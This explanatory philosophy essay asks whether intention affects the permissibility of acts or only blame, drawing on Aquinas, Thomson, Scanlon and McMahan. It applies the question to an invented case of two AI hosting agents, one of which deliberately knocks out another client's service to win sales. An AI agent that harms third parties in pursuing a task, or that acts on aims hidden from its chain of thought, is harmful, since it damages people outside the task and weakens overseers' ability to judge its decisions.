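# Whether intentions affect the permissibility of AI actions or only the blame for them

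## What it means to ask whether an AI system's intention matters

Moral philosophers disagree about whether an agent's intention affects the permissibility of an act. On an old and still common view, a person who aims to harm someone may act wrongly even when another person who causes the same harm as a side effect does not. Judith Jarvis Thomson, T. M. Scanlon and others reject this view. They hold that the intention behind an act is evidence about the agent, and that whether the act is permissible depends on other facts. The dispute is about human beings, and most of its examples come from war and medicine, but a similar practical question now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. Some of the work companies give these agents can cause harm, so whoever writes the rules for it has to decide whether to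 forbid causing certain harms or only aiming at them.

People who ask whether an intention "matters" may be asking whether it affects the permissibility of the act, meaning whether the agent may do it given the reasons for and against. They may also be asking whether it affects the agent's blameworthiness, meaning whether the agent is open to criticism for how it decided or for what the act shows about its attitudes. Permissibility and blameworthiness can differ. Someone who repays a loan on time purely to embarrass a friend who has defaulted acts permissibly, but he can be criticized for his spite. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial is not to blame, even though there was decisive reason not to inject it.

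Whether a rule should refer to intention is a further question, which a view about permissibility or blame does not settle. Police fine drivers for speeding whatever the drivers were trying to achieve, partly because a camera can measure speed but not purpose. A legislature could adopt that policy while believing that purpose matters a great deal morally. Conversely, an overseer who thinks intention has no bearing on what an agent may do could still want a rule about it, if agents that aim at harm are more likely to do further harm.

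### Intended effects, side effects and the doctrine of double effect

An intended effect is one the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. A foreseen side effect is one the agent expects but does not aim at. According to the book *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, the difference lies in the agent's relation to the effect, since the agent both seeks and causes an intended effect but only causes a side effect. Intending an effect does not require liking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a dentist who probes a tooth and asks where it hurts. The dentist causes pain as a means of finding the trouble and may be sorry about it.

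"Foreseen" is a slightly misleading word, as Roughley argues in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*. Someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover, also accepts that risk as part of her choice. So aiming at a result and accepting it both involve opting for it, and anyone who draws a moral distinction between them has to explain why aiming should count for more.

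According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means to that good end. Historians usually trace the idea to Aquinas's thirteenth-century article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, in the *Summa Theologica*. Augustine had denied that a private person may kill to save his own life. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. An act of self-defence can save the defender and kill the attacker, and it is lawful because the defender intends to save his own life, provided he uses no more force than he needs. Aquinas made an exception for people with public authority, such as soldiers, who may intend to kill if they do it for the common good and not out of private animosity.

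Scholars dispute whether Aquinas's account of self-defence is already the modern doctrine, partly because they disagree about what he meant by "intend". If he used the word only for a person's ultimate end, he was allowing the defender to kill deliberately as a means of staying alive, which the modern doctrine forbids. The Jesuit Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, replied that it is hard to reconcile with the exception for soldiers. Aquinas wrote that soldiers may "intend" to kill, but only for the sake of the common good, so Mangan concluded that he must have used the word for means as well. Macias (2022), in *The Double-Effect Principle*, denies that Aquinas held the modern doctrine, arguing that he was justifying self-defence and offered no general method for weighing good effects against bad ones. Charles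 René Billuart, a French Dominican, first used the two effects for that purpose in the mid-eighteenth century, and the Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury gave the principle its influential form in 1851.

By 1949, when Mangan was writing, Catholic moralists agreed in substance on four conditions. All of them must hold before a person may do something that she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect:

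1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. She has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

People tend to forget the doctrine's fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor cannot justify a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying he only meant to stop the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. The traditional Catholic form bans intended killing absolutely, but a secular version may only require a stronger justification for an intended harm than for the same harm as a side effect.

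Roughley complains that the doctrine's advocates have often conflated a claim about permissibility, that the agent may bring about the harm she merely accepts, with a claim about attribution, that the harm is less hers. Thomson and Scanlon dispute the claim about permissibility, as do many others. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, estimated that most moral philosophers had accepted the relevance of intention to permissibility until about forty years earlier, and that double effect had since probably become a minority position. He thinks the arguments behind this shift are weak. The view that gained ground, known as the irrelevance view, is that intention does not affect whether an act is permissible, except in special cases. Everyone admits some exceptions, such as when someone who has promised to act only with a certain intention breaks the promise by acting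 with a different one.

### The two bombers

The standard example compares two pilots. In McMahan's version, both are fighting on the just side of a war, and both make the same movements to bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Either raid destroys both buildings and kills the children. Each pilot's ultimate goal is victory. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility, which will give his side a decisive advantage. He expects the children's deaths but does not aim at them. The terror bomber hits the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. He wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering.

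Neither bomber wants the deaths for their own sake, so the doctrine distinguishes them only if "intend" covers means as well as ends. Under the doctrine, the tactical bomber may go ahead if the military gain is great enough, but the terror bomber may not. Thomson used the same pair to argue against the doctrine. She held that a pilot does not settle whether he may drop the bombs by examining his own aims.

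The example has a historical basis. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, recalls that in June 1940 the British authorities still required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November Bomber Command had instructions to aim at the centres of cities. Writers were already applying the doctrine to bombing at the time. Di Nucci's main complaint is that the philosophers' version of the example leaves too much open. In some versions the pilots have different options, and the terror bomber may have no munitions plant to attack, which might explain whatever moral difference people see. If the pilots have the same options and agree about what would weaken the enemy, it is puzzling that they form different intentions at all. If they have the same options but disagree about what would weaken the enemy, the tactical bomber might have done just what the terror bomber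 did, had he shared the terror bomber's beliefs.

Di Nucci also reports that he looked for the supposed intuition experimentally and found no evidence of it, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrasting verdicts on the two pilots as widely affirmed. The bomber example is probably weaker evidence for the doctrine than its fame suggests, but it still clearly shows what the doctrine implies when two acts differ only in aim.

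### The capacity case

The same structure carries over to AI agents. The following case is an invented illustration, and no real incident lies behind it.

A company hosts online services for several clients and uses AI agents to run them. An operator tells an agent to increase completed orders at one client's shop. The agent can do this by moving computing capacity to the shop from a second client's service. This makes the shop's pages load faster, so more visitors finish their orders. It also takes the second service down, which sends that service's customers to the shop. Agent A moves the capacity to speed up the shop's pages, while Agent B does it to cause the outage. Both issue the same command, and everything that follows is the same, including how many orders the shop gains and how long the second service is down.

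Di Nucci's warning applies here, so the rest of the set-up has to match as well. A and B have the same instruction and the same options, and each expects both the speed-up and the outage. They differ in which effect counts in favour of the move. A would still have moved the capacity if the second service had somehow stayed up, and B would not. It was hard to see where such a difference between the pilots could come from, but it is easier to imagine in software. Developers might have trained the two agents differently, so that the same forecast leads each to the same command for a different reason. The example assumes that A and B have aims in the sense that a pilot does, though whether any language model ever does is a separate question.

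For the example to bear on permissibility, we must also suppose that A's move is acceptable, perhaps because the second client pays a low price for capacity that the host may withdraw at any time. Many people will think that no agent may knock out one client's service to win sales for another, and if they are right, A and B both act impermissibly whatever their aims. The bomber case already includes a similar supposition, since it stipulates that the military gain is large enough to justify the tactical raid. If A's move is acceptable, a defender of double effect will be inclined to say that B's is not. Someone who holds the irrelevance view will say that B's move is acceptable too, and may add that B decided badly. The hosting company could accept either answer and still not know what to put in its agents' instructions.

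### Three kinds of AI rule

Some rules for AI are instructions that developers train a model to follow. OpenAI publishes a long set of them, the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision lists "faithfulness to human intent" among five core values, but this means the intent of the people the model works for, not the model's own. Another of the five is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That wording covers the outage whether the agent aims at it or merely expects it.

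In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI wrote that agents should fill in the details of underspecified instructions, such as "Raise completed orders", while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a newer rule that models must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. It is odder still in the vocabulary of double effect, because the outage is a side effect for A and a means for B, so a strict reading of the rule would apply to A but not to B. OpenAI surely doesn't want that result, but the slip shows how easily a rule can draw a distinction about aims that nobody intended.

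Evaluators test a model from the outside, by what it has done. OpenAI, for example, measured overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A test that scores only the outage gives A and B the same mark. Scoring the aim requires evidence of what each agent was trying to achieve, which the record of commands doesn't contain because the commands are identical. Evaluators could look for it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. A's might mention loading times and B's might mention the second client's stranded customers, though a model can also act on considerations that never appear in the text.

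Finally, laws bind the people and companies that develop or use AI systems. One example is the European Union's AI Act. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British institute BISI on the report of the same name, gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin. A legislator who wants liability to depend on intention must decide whose intention counts. If the operator had told the agent to take the second client offline, a court could examine the operator's intention in the usual way, without a theory of the agent's intention. In the capacity case, the operator asked only for more orders, and the agent chose how to get them.

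## Thomson's argument that a bad aim does not make an act impermissible

McMahan calls Judith Jarvis Thomson the most influential critic of the idea that intention affects permissibility. Thomson believed that people have rights, which can forbid killing one person even to save another. She was not a consequentialist, who judges acts only by how good their results are, so she could not dismiss double effect just because it can prevent good results. She argued against it with a few short examples that philosophers still debate.

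### The pilot who looks inward

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, came to the subject while asking when a person may kill to save her own life. Suppose a pilot with orders to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital asks us whether he may. A believer in double effect seems bound to say that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson called this a "queer performance" and doubted that anyone could really want the pilot to decide by "looking inward" for his intention. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

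1. If intention affects permissibility, then whether the pilot may drop the bombs depends on what he would be aiming at.
2. In that case, he has to find out what he would be aiming at before he can decide whether he may drop them.
3. But that is no way for a pilot to decide. He needs to know about the factory, the children and the war.
4. So intention does not affect whether he may drop the bombs.

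In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon gives a variant in which a commander describes a planned raid to the prime minister and asks whether it is morally permissible. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that this depends on the commander's intentions.

McMahan replies that people who want to act permissibly usually settle on an intention only after working out what they may do, so they have none to examine when they ask whether they may act. A pilot who learns that the factory is important enough to justify the raid can then set out to destroy the factory. The terror bomber, by contrast, already has his reason for dropping the bombs. But he can ask whether he may drop them for that reason, and there is nothing odd about telling him no.

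On this reply, the second step of the argument does not follow from the first. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, also thinks the argument fails, although he defends the irrelevance view himself. He says that the answer to the pilot sounds absurd only to people who already believe that intentions don't matter, so the example begs the question. That seems right, but the example still raises a difficulty for defenders of double effect, because the pilot's deliberation is nearly all about the factory and the hospital. Defenders have to explain what a restriction on his aims adds once he has established that the raid's benefits outweigh its harms.

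Thomson's position also has a problem, because if aims don't matter, she needs another account of what is wrong with terror bombing. She suggested that it may be wrong only because it is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war. She saw that this leaves open whether terror bombing is permissible when it is necessary. Many people will find it harder to believe that it could be permissible than to believe anything in the advice to the pilot.

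### Agents A and B look inward

Suppose the hosting company in the capacity case told its agents that they may take capacity from another client's service as long as they are not aiming at the outage. Before issuing the command, each agent would have to check whether it aimed to speed up the shop's pages or to take the other service down. Both agents would find the same facts about the second client's contract, the likely length of the outage and the number of extra orders. Only their answers about their aims would differ, so A could go ahead and B could not. Thomson would presumably object that the agents had already established that the outage was acceptable given the benefits, and that they were now checking something that made no difference to anyone the command affected.

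McMahan's point about undecided agents doesn't help much here, because training has already fixed which effect counts in favour of the move for A and for B. B is like the terror bomber who already has his reason. B can conclude that it may not move the capacity for the sake of the outage, but it is less clear what it should do instead. If it leaves the capacity alone, the shop loses orders that A would have won for it permissibly. If B manages to adopt A's aim, it issues the same command with the same effects. The new aim would change B's behaviour only if something unexpected happened. For example, if the second service stayed up on a backup, an agent with A's aim would be finished, but an agent with B's aim would have a reason to try again.

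### Alfred and the cure

In Thomson's example, Alfred's wife is dying, and he wants her to die sooner. He buys something that he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson asks whether he may give it to her and answers "Surely yes", since she needs it to live. He would be giving it to her in order to kill her, so a person can act permissibly while trying to commit murder.

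A natural response is that Alfred may give his wife the stuff but may not give it to her *to kill her*. Thomson granted that this could be true, though it would be odd to say it to Alfred. But it conflicts with the principle that if doing one thing would in fact mean doing a second, and you may not do the second, then you may not do the first either. Giving her the stuff would in fact mean giving it to kill her. So, on this principle, if Alfred may not give it to kill her, he may not give it to her at all, and she dies. Thomson thought the principle was mistaken, but she didn't rely on that. She argued that anyone who accepts it has to allow that Alfred may give his wife the stuff to kill her, because he plainly may give it to her.

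McMahan defends the natural response, which is that Alfred may give his wife the stuff with an acceptable intention, and may even have a duty to if it is cheap, but may not give it to her with the intention of killing her. What he may do depends on his options, not on which of them he is willing to take. His refusal to consider the decent option doesn't make the best of the remaining ones permissible.

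McMahan admits a difficulty with this. As long as Alfred believes that the stuff is poison, he can't see any decent reason for giving it to his wife. McMahan attributes this to Alfred's false belief, not his malice. Suppose Alfred loves his wife and wants to save her, but reasonably believes that the cure is poison. Thomson would still say that he may give it to her, because Thomson thought that an agent's beliefs are as irrelevant to permissibility as his intentions. Most philosophers, however, distinguish between what is permissible given the facts, given the agent's evidence and given his beliefs. A loving Alfred may give his wife the stuff given the facts, but not given his evidence. Whether he may give it to her therefore has no single answer, even when nobody has a bad intention.

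McMahan is right that the example mixes two things, Alfred's malice and his mistake, and it is hard to tell which one we are reacting to. A better test would use a malicious agent with true beliefs.

### The doctor who wants revenge

Thomson (1999), in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, provides a case of this kind. The paper criticizes two moral arguments against legalizing the practice. As Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, quotes it, the case involves a doctor who would inject a lethal drug out of revenge, although her patient desperately wants the drug to relieve his pain. We are to assume that nothing else will relieve the pain and that the drug will certainly kill him. In real life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a mistake to think that opioids given for pain tend to hasten death. If we also suppose that no other doctor is available,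 the argument is:

1. If double effect is true, this doctor may not inject the drug, because she would be aiming at the patient's death.
2. If she may not inject it, the patient has to go on suffering.
3. It can't be right that he has to go on suffering because of what is in the doctor's mind.
4. So double effect is false, and her intention has no bearing on whether she may inject.

Thomson also imagined a doctor who can't work out whether she is aiming only to relieve the pain. Double effect seems to imply that she should hold back too, but Cavanaugh thinks it need not. The doctor knows that she wants to relieve the pain, but can't rule out that she also wants the patient dead. Since nobody else can help him, a believer in double effect could advise her to go ahead. That advice is sensible, although by following it she runs some risk of doing what the doctrine forbids.

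The vengeful doctor is a harder case. A defender of double effect can say that the doctor should inject the drug in order to relieve the pain, since she, unlike Alfred, knows that it will. Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, argues that people can choose which plan to act on, even if they can't make themselves act for a particular reason. Two plans may involve the same injection but differ in what the doctor would do if it had a different result. If the patient survived and his pain was gone, a doctor who planned to relieve pain would have succeeded, while one who planned to kill him would have to decide what to do about having failed.

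Thomson can stipulate that this doctor will inject out of revenge or not at all. Cavanaugh accepts the stipulation and concludes that the doctor has put herself in a moral dilemma, so that she wrongs the patient whether she injects or not. Thomson didn't believe in such dilemmas. She thought that people ought to do only what they can do, so it is incorrect to say that someone with one banana ought to give it to each of two people. Cavanaugh answers that the doctor could have done better earlier, before she came to hate her patient. He cites Aquinas, who described a man with a duty to give alms who would give them only out of vanity. That man does wrong whether or not he gives, though Aquinas also thought he could escape the dilemma by dropping the bad intention.

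Cavanaugh may well be right about how the doctor got into this position, but that doesn't settle what she should do now. Nearly everyone would want her to inject, and Cavanaugh supposes that most people would rather die painlessly at the hands of a vengeful doctor than in agony. A defender of double effect could call injecting the lesser of two wrongs, but then its being impermissible no longer settles whether she should do it. This makes the doctor Thomson's strongest case. It doesn't refute double effect, because a defender can accept that both choices are wrong or insist that the doctor can always inject to relieve the pain. But the first answer gives up some of the guidance that a principle about permissibility should provide, and the second depends on how much control people have over their aims.

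Thomson added a weaker argument about onlookers. If we love the patient, we want the doctor to inject. In the passage that Walen quotes, Thomson says that if injecting were impermissible, morality would call for us to be ashamed of wanting it. Walen replies with a story in which Ben is about to murder Ana. Charlie doesn't know this, but he has a gun and is wondering whether to murder Ben. Deborah sees all this and has time to shout one word. Walen thinks she may shout "Shoot!", even though Charlie would be acting as wrongly as someone who attempts murder. McMahan agrees that we may encourage an act that is wrong only because of the agent's intention, and he thinks a commander may even send a pilot whose intention is bad. We can want the good that an act will do without approving of the person who does it, so we need not be ashamed of wanting the doctor to inject.

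### The trolley on a loop

Thomson published another counterexample in a 1985 paper on the trolley problem. In the basic case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn it. Most also think she may not save the five by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. Double effect offers a neat explanation, since the death on the side track is a side effect, whereas the large man's body is the means of stopping the trolley.

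In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main one. If the trolley didn't hit the one person on the side track, it would come round and kill the five from the other direction. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit that person. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. If she is right, the bystander may kill one person as a means of saving five, and double effect gives the wrong answer.

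Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, has questioned whether the bystander really intends the collision. She argues that someone can do something only because it will have a certain result, yet not intend that result. McMahan thinks that Michael Otsuka has decisively answered her. McMahan's own objection is that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. He imagines that, after throwing the switch, the bystander discovers that she can free the man on the side track before the trolley arrives. In the basic case she would obviously have to free him. McMahan thinks that she must also free him in Loop, even though the five will then die, because keeping him there would be much like pushing the large man onto the track. And if saving five people doesn't justify keeping him in the trolley's path, it hardly seems to justify sending the trolley towards him.

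People who are confident that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop could reply that she may also leave the man where he is. McMahan's variant doesn't prove them wrong, but it shows that they must accept more than the claim that extra track makes no moral difference. Even if they are right, Loop refutes only an absolute ban on killing as a means. Someone who holds that intended harm merely needs a stronger justification could say that saving five lives is strong enough, but would then have to explain why it doesn't justify pushing the large man.

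McMahan reports that by 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about the basic case. She now thought that the bystander may not turn the trolley even there, roughly because a bystander who would not sacrifice herself for the five has no right to sacrifice someone else. On that view, Loop loses its starting premise that turning the trolley is permissible without the extra track. Cavanaugh notes that Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley in 1967, first denied that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters morally, and later wrote that she had been wrong. Loop is probably weak evidence, because the verdicts it depends on are so unstable.

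### "May he do it?" and "Is he a bad person?"

Thomson also tried to explain why so many people think that intention affects permissibility. She thought they confuse whether a person may do something with whether doing it shows that he is a bad person. The vengeful doctor's injection shows something bad about the doctor, but she may still give it.

In the earlier paper, Thomson based this on a general claim about fault. People can act wrongly without being at fault, and she argued that they can also be at fault without acting wrongly, as Alfred is. She thought intention matters morally only because a person can be at fault for acting on a bad one. So if fault doesn't affect permissibility, intention doesn't either. She suspected that people who disagree see morality as only a set of instructions for being virtuous, an attitude she called "moral solipsism".

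Markoč points out that defenders of double effect need not accept Thomson's claim that intention matters only by way of fault. They can say that a bad intention counts directly against the act and also makes the agent blameworthy, so the agent's fault isn't what makes the act impermissible. This is a good objection, and it means that Thomson can't show that intention is irrelevant to permissibility just by showing that fault is.

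Cavanaugh goes further and argues that a seriously bad agent implies a seriously bad act. On this view, agents perform acts as dancers perform dances, and a bad dancer dances badly. But a dance consists only of the dancing, whereas an injection also relieves someone's pain. A potter might be a better comparison, since even a bad potter sometimes makes a good pot. Cavanaugh excludes pots because they are separate from the activity of making them, but the patient's relief is separate from the doctor's activity in much the same way.

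There is a little evidence about whether people confuse permissibility with character or blame. Markoč ran an online survey about a bomber who carries out a justified raid on a factory while secretly aiming only to kill the civilians nearby. In one group, 72% said that he acts impermissibly. In another group, which Markoč had warned against this confusion, 54% said so. Each group had only about fifty people and the sampling wasn't random, so the gap could be partly chance. Markoč concludes that confusion explains at most some people's judgements. He also cites interviews with eighteen Australian palliative care specialists, who widely agreed that giving lethal drugs is permissible only if the intention is to relieve the patient's anguish. It seems unlikely that they were all just confusing a wrong act with a bad character.

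Jonathan Bennett also rejected the relevance of intention, but he raised a different doubt. As Scanlon explains in the paper with Dancy, we can learn about a person's character from her ultimate ends and from what she is willing to put up with in pursuing them. It is much less clear that using a harm as a means shows a worse character than accepting the same harm as a side effect. The vengeful doctor seems bad because revenge is her ultimate end. The two bombers both want victory and are prepared to kill the same children for it. The terror bomber might be anguished about this and search hard for another way, while the tactical bomber might not think about the children at all. According to McMahan, Bennett demanded that both bombers feel compunction and look for less lethal alternatives.

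If Bennett is right, Thomson's explanation works for the doctor but not for the bombers. People who mistook judgements of character for judgements of permissibility would have reason to judge the terror bomber more harshly only if they thought he had the worse character. The capacity case raises the same problem, because A and B both aim to get the shop more orders, and the outage is only B's means of getting them. Scanlon agrees that people are confusing two things, but he thinks they confuse using a principle to decide what to do with using it to assess how someone decided.

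## Scanlon's argument that intention matters for judging how an agent decided

Scanlon first made this diagnosis in his half of a 2000 paper with Dancy, and he extended it in a short book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Thomson never settled what makes terror bombing wrong if the bomber's aim doesn't. Scanlon argues that it is wrong because the people who order it have no adequate justification for killing civilians, and that their aim matters only for judging how they reached their decision.

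### Three hospital cases

Scanlon admits that double effect is attractive, and he begins with a set of cases where it seems to give the right explanation.

In Drug Shortage, six patients will soon die of the same disease. The hospital has enough medicine to cure five of them, but the sixth has a more advanced case and would need the whole supply. In Transplant, five patients need organs, and a sixth person has come in for a check-up. The doctors could give him a lethal injection instead of the inoculation he expects, and use his organs to save the five. Everyone agrees that the doctors may treat the five in Drug Shortage but may not kill the sixth person in Transplant.

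The difference between killing and letting die would explain both verdicts, so Scanlon adds a third case, Drug/Transplant. Five patients need organs, and a sixth has the disease from Drug Shortage. The doctors have the medicine he needs, but if they withhold it, he will die with his organs intact for the other five. Everyone Scanlon asked thought the doctors must treat him. Yet the doctors in Drug Shortage also withheld the medicine from the sixth patient, and nobody called that killing. Double effect seems to explain the difference, because the death in Drug Shortage is a side effect, whereas in Drug/Transplant the doctors would withhold the medicine in order to have a dead donor.

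Scanlon explains why withholding the medicine is wrong without appealing to the doctors' intentions. Doctors have a duty to treat their patients. The duty has exceptions, such as when other patients need the same scarce medicine, but there is no exception for when other patients could use the sick man's organs. In Drug/Transplant nobody else needs the medicine, so the doctors have a decisive reason to give it to him. A doctor who withheld it out of laziness, with no thought of transplants, would also act wrongly, which suggests that Scanlon is right to leave intentions out of the explanation.

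Hospitals have special duties to patients, so Scanlon gives a similar example about a driver. She hears on the radio that a car has stalled while taking medicine to a dying man. She could easily restart it, and she should. If another stalled car is carrying medicine to five people, and she can't reach both, she may help the five. But suppose there is only the first car, and five people elsewhere will get the dying man's organs if he dies soon. She may not drive home and let him die, even though she has no special duty to him.

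### Principles and their exceptions

Scanlon's argument depends on how he understands moral principles. He thinks a principle identifies facts that normally count decisively for or against an act, and the kinds of fact that justify an exception. Treating principles as orders, such as "Don't kill", is misleading in his view. An act is impermissible if the reasons against it are decisive in the circumstances.

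Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Scanlon finds them using contractualism, his general theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. For example, promising would be pointless if people could break promises whenever they liked, but too great a burden if they had to keep them whatever happened. So a heavy burden may release someone from a promise, though less easily if she could have foreseen it when she made the promise.

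The same method applies to the organ case. The five patients would benefit from an exception that let doctors withhold the medicine, but Scanlon denies that this gives them a reasonable complaint against a principle without that exception. His reason is that the exception would treat everyone's body as a resource on which everyone has an equal claim. In self-defence, by contrast, the defender injures his attacker to keep the attacker's body from killing him, and it is hard to deny him a claim to that.

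Scanlon tentatively suggests a general constraint that, except in self-defence, nobody may justify killing or injuring a person without his consent by citing the advantages that others would get from his death or injury. In practice this is close to double effect, because someone who kills to obtain those advantages usually has no other justification. Thomson's Loop case is a problem for the constraint. Scanlon agrees with her that the bystander may turn the trolley, but the five survive only because it hits the one, and the constraint seems to rule out citing that benefit. He concedes that a defensible version may have to be weaker and more complicated. He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained the distinction between aims, but he has only partly explained the distinction between benefits that he puts in its place.

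The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that explanations of this kind are ad hoc and less unified than double effect. Wołk (2025) replies in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the exceptions come from the single method of asking what people could reasonably reject. This reply answers the objection only if the method gives definite results, which it has not yet done in the Loop case.

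Dancy, in his half of the Scanlon and Dancy paper, questions Scanlon's whole conception of principles, including his rejection of the more usual view that a principle supplies a reason which other reasons can outweigh. The dispute bears on intention because, on the usual view, a bad aim could be one more reason against an act. But Scanlon's account of the hospital cases doesn't depend on his conception of principles. Someone who prefers to weigh reasons can agree with him that the usefulness of a patient's organs doesn't count in favour of letting the patient die.

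### Deliberative and critical use

According to Scanlon, people use a principle in two ways. In its deliberative use, they ask what someone may do and answer by citing the facts for and against the act. In its critical use, they ask how someone decided, including which facts she treated as reasons and how much weight she gave them. In 2000 he called these uses prospective and retrospective. His later names, deliberative and critical, are better, as Markoč notes, because we can also ask whether a past act was permissible.

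Suppose a man breaks a promise because he can make money by doing so. We can criticize him for treating his own profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he shouldn't break it, we would have said that he had promised. It would have been strange to answer that he would be aiming at a profit. His interest in the money explains how he came to break the promise, but the act was wrong because he had promised.

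Scanlon thinks that people who accept double effect make a similar mistake about terror bombing. They correctly see that the planners reasoned badly when they treated the terror of the population as a justification for killing civilians, but then conclude that the bombing is wrong because of this bad reasoning. The mistake is easy to make because people who act without a justification have usually taken something else for one.

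Bennett's doubt about whether the terror bomber has a worse character than the tactical bomber is less of a problem for Scanlon's diagnosis than for Thomson's. Scanlon needs to claim only that the terror bomber treated something as a reason for the raid that wasn't one.

Markoč shares Scanlon's conclusion but rejects his diagnosis of why people believe in double effect. Defenders of double effect can keep deliberative and critical use apart and still answer "May he drop the bombs?" with more than a yes or no. They might say that he may drop them to destroy the factory but not to kill the children. This amounts to claiming that there are reasons against acting *for* certain reasons, and the distinction between the two uses does not rule that out. Markoč seems right about this. Scanlon has shown that confusing the two uses could lead someone to believe in double effect, but a person could also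 believe in it without that confusion.

Lippert-Rasmussen tries to show that defenders of double effect don't make this mistake. He compares two bombers, in an example Wołk describes. The altruistic terror bomber would earn money from her raid but ignores this, and kills civilians only to end the war and keep total civilian deaths down. The selfish tactical bomber cares nothing for civilians and bombs an ammunition factory purely for the money. His deliberation looks worse than hers. If defenders of double effect were judging how well people deliberate, they should be harder on his raid, but they call hers impermissible.

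Wołk replies that the altruist is the one who fails to deliberate. This is hard to believe of someone who has considered the total number of deaths and set her own profit aside. Scanlon has a better reply. He too thinks the altruist's raid is impermissible, because it has no military justification, so he has to explain only why people give the wrong reason for that verdict. Still, Lippert-Rasmussen's pair shows that people don't treat all bad deliberation as making an act impermissible. If there is a confusion, it must be limited to cases where the agent is mistaken about what could justify the harm.

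### A terror bomber with a tactical justification

Scanlon assumes that the principle for war is roughly that combatants may use deadly force that would normally be wrong, but only for a military objective. They must also take enough care to limit civilian casualties, and the casualties they expect must be proportionate to the importance of the objective. A munitions plant is a military objective, but the civilians who live near it are not, even if killing them would shorten the war. So a raid that does nothing except kill civilians is impermissible whatever the pilots or their commanders are thinking.

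A defender of double effect might ask why civilian deaths can't be a military objective, if not because it is wrong to aim at them. To answer, Scanlon would have to appeal to his constraint on benefits, so this part of his position is only as strong as that constraint.

Unlike the usual terror bomber, the one in McMahan's version of the example also destroys the military facility, so the tactical bomber's justification is available to him. Scanlon says that a raid which destroys a plant and also demoralizes the country is permissible if and only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. It follows that this terror bomber may drop his bombs, though he is still open to severe criticism for treating the children's deaths as the point of the raid. If the facility were not important enough to justify the raid, neither pilot could justify it by also counting the enemy's fear.

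Agent B in the capacity case is in the same position. If the extra orders from faster pages and the terms of the second client's contract are enough to justify the move, B may make it, and B's mistake is to count the customers stranded by the outage as a reason. But suppose the move is worthwhile only if the stranded customers' orders count too. If a benefit of that kind can't justify an outage, A may not move the capacity either, even though A isn't aiming at the outage. Scanlon's constraint is about death and injury, so applying it to an outage extends it. But anyone who does apply it can separate the orders that come from faster pages from those that come from stranded customers without knowing what either agent was aiming at, and a company could write its agents' instructions in the same form.

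### When intention matters indirectly

Scanlon doesn't claim that intention never affects permissibility. In 2000 he said that showing this would take a more general argument, and that he wasn't sure one could succeed. He accepts that intention can matter derivatively, that is, because of some more basic consideration.

An intention sometimes matters because it helps predict what will happen. In an example from *Moral Dimensions* that Markoč discusses, a man buys rat poison to kill his wife. Scanlon compares this with buying the poison for a neighbour who will use it to kill his own wife. Both purchases are wrong because they help bring about a murder, and the first man's intention matters because it makes the murder likely. In real wars, a pilot who wants to kill civilians will probably do more damage than one who doesn't. An overseer could have the same worry about what B would do if the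 outage didn't happen.

It is hard to say how far this goes. If the man has to get up early to buy the poison, Scanlon says that getting up early is not wrong, because the man could still abandon his plan. But he could also abandon it after buying the poison, so the same reasoning would seem to excuse the purchase. Markoč tries to defend Scanlon by distinguishing descriptions of the act. The man is permitted to buy the poison, but not to buy it, or to get up early, in order to kill his wife. Markoč insists that the reason against doing these things is just the reason against murdering her. Even so, it is a little awkward for someone who thinks intentions are irrelevant to need descriptions that mention them.

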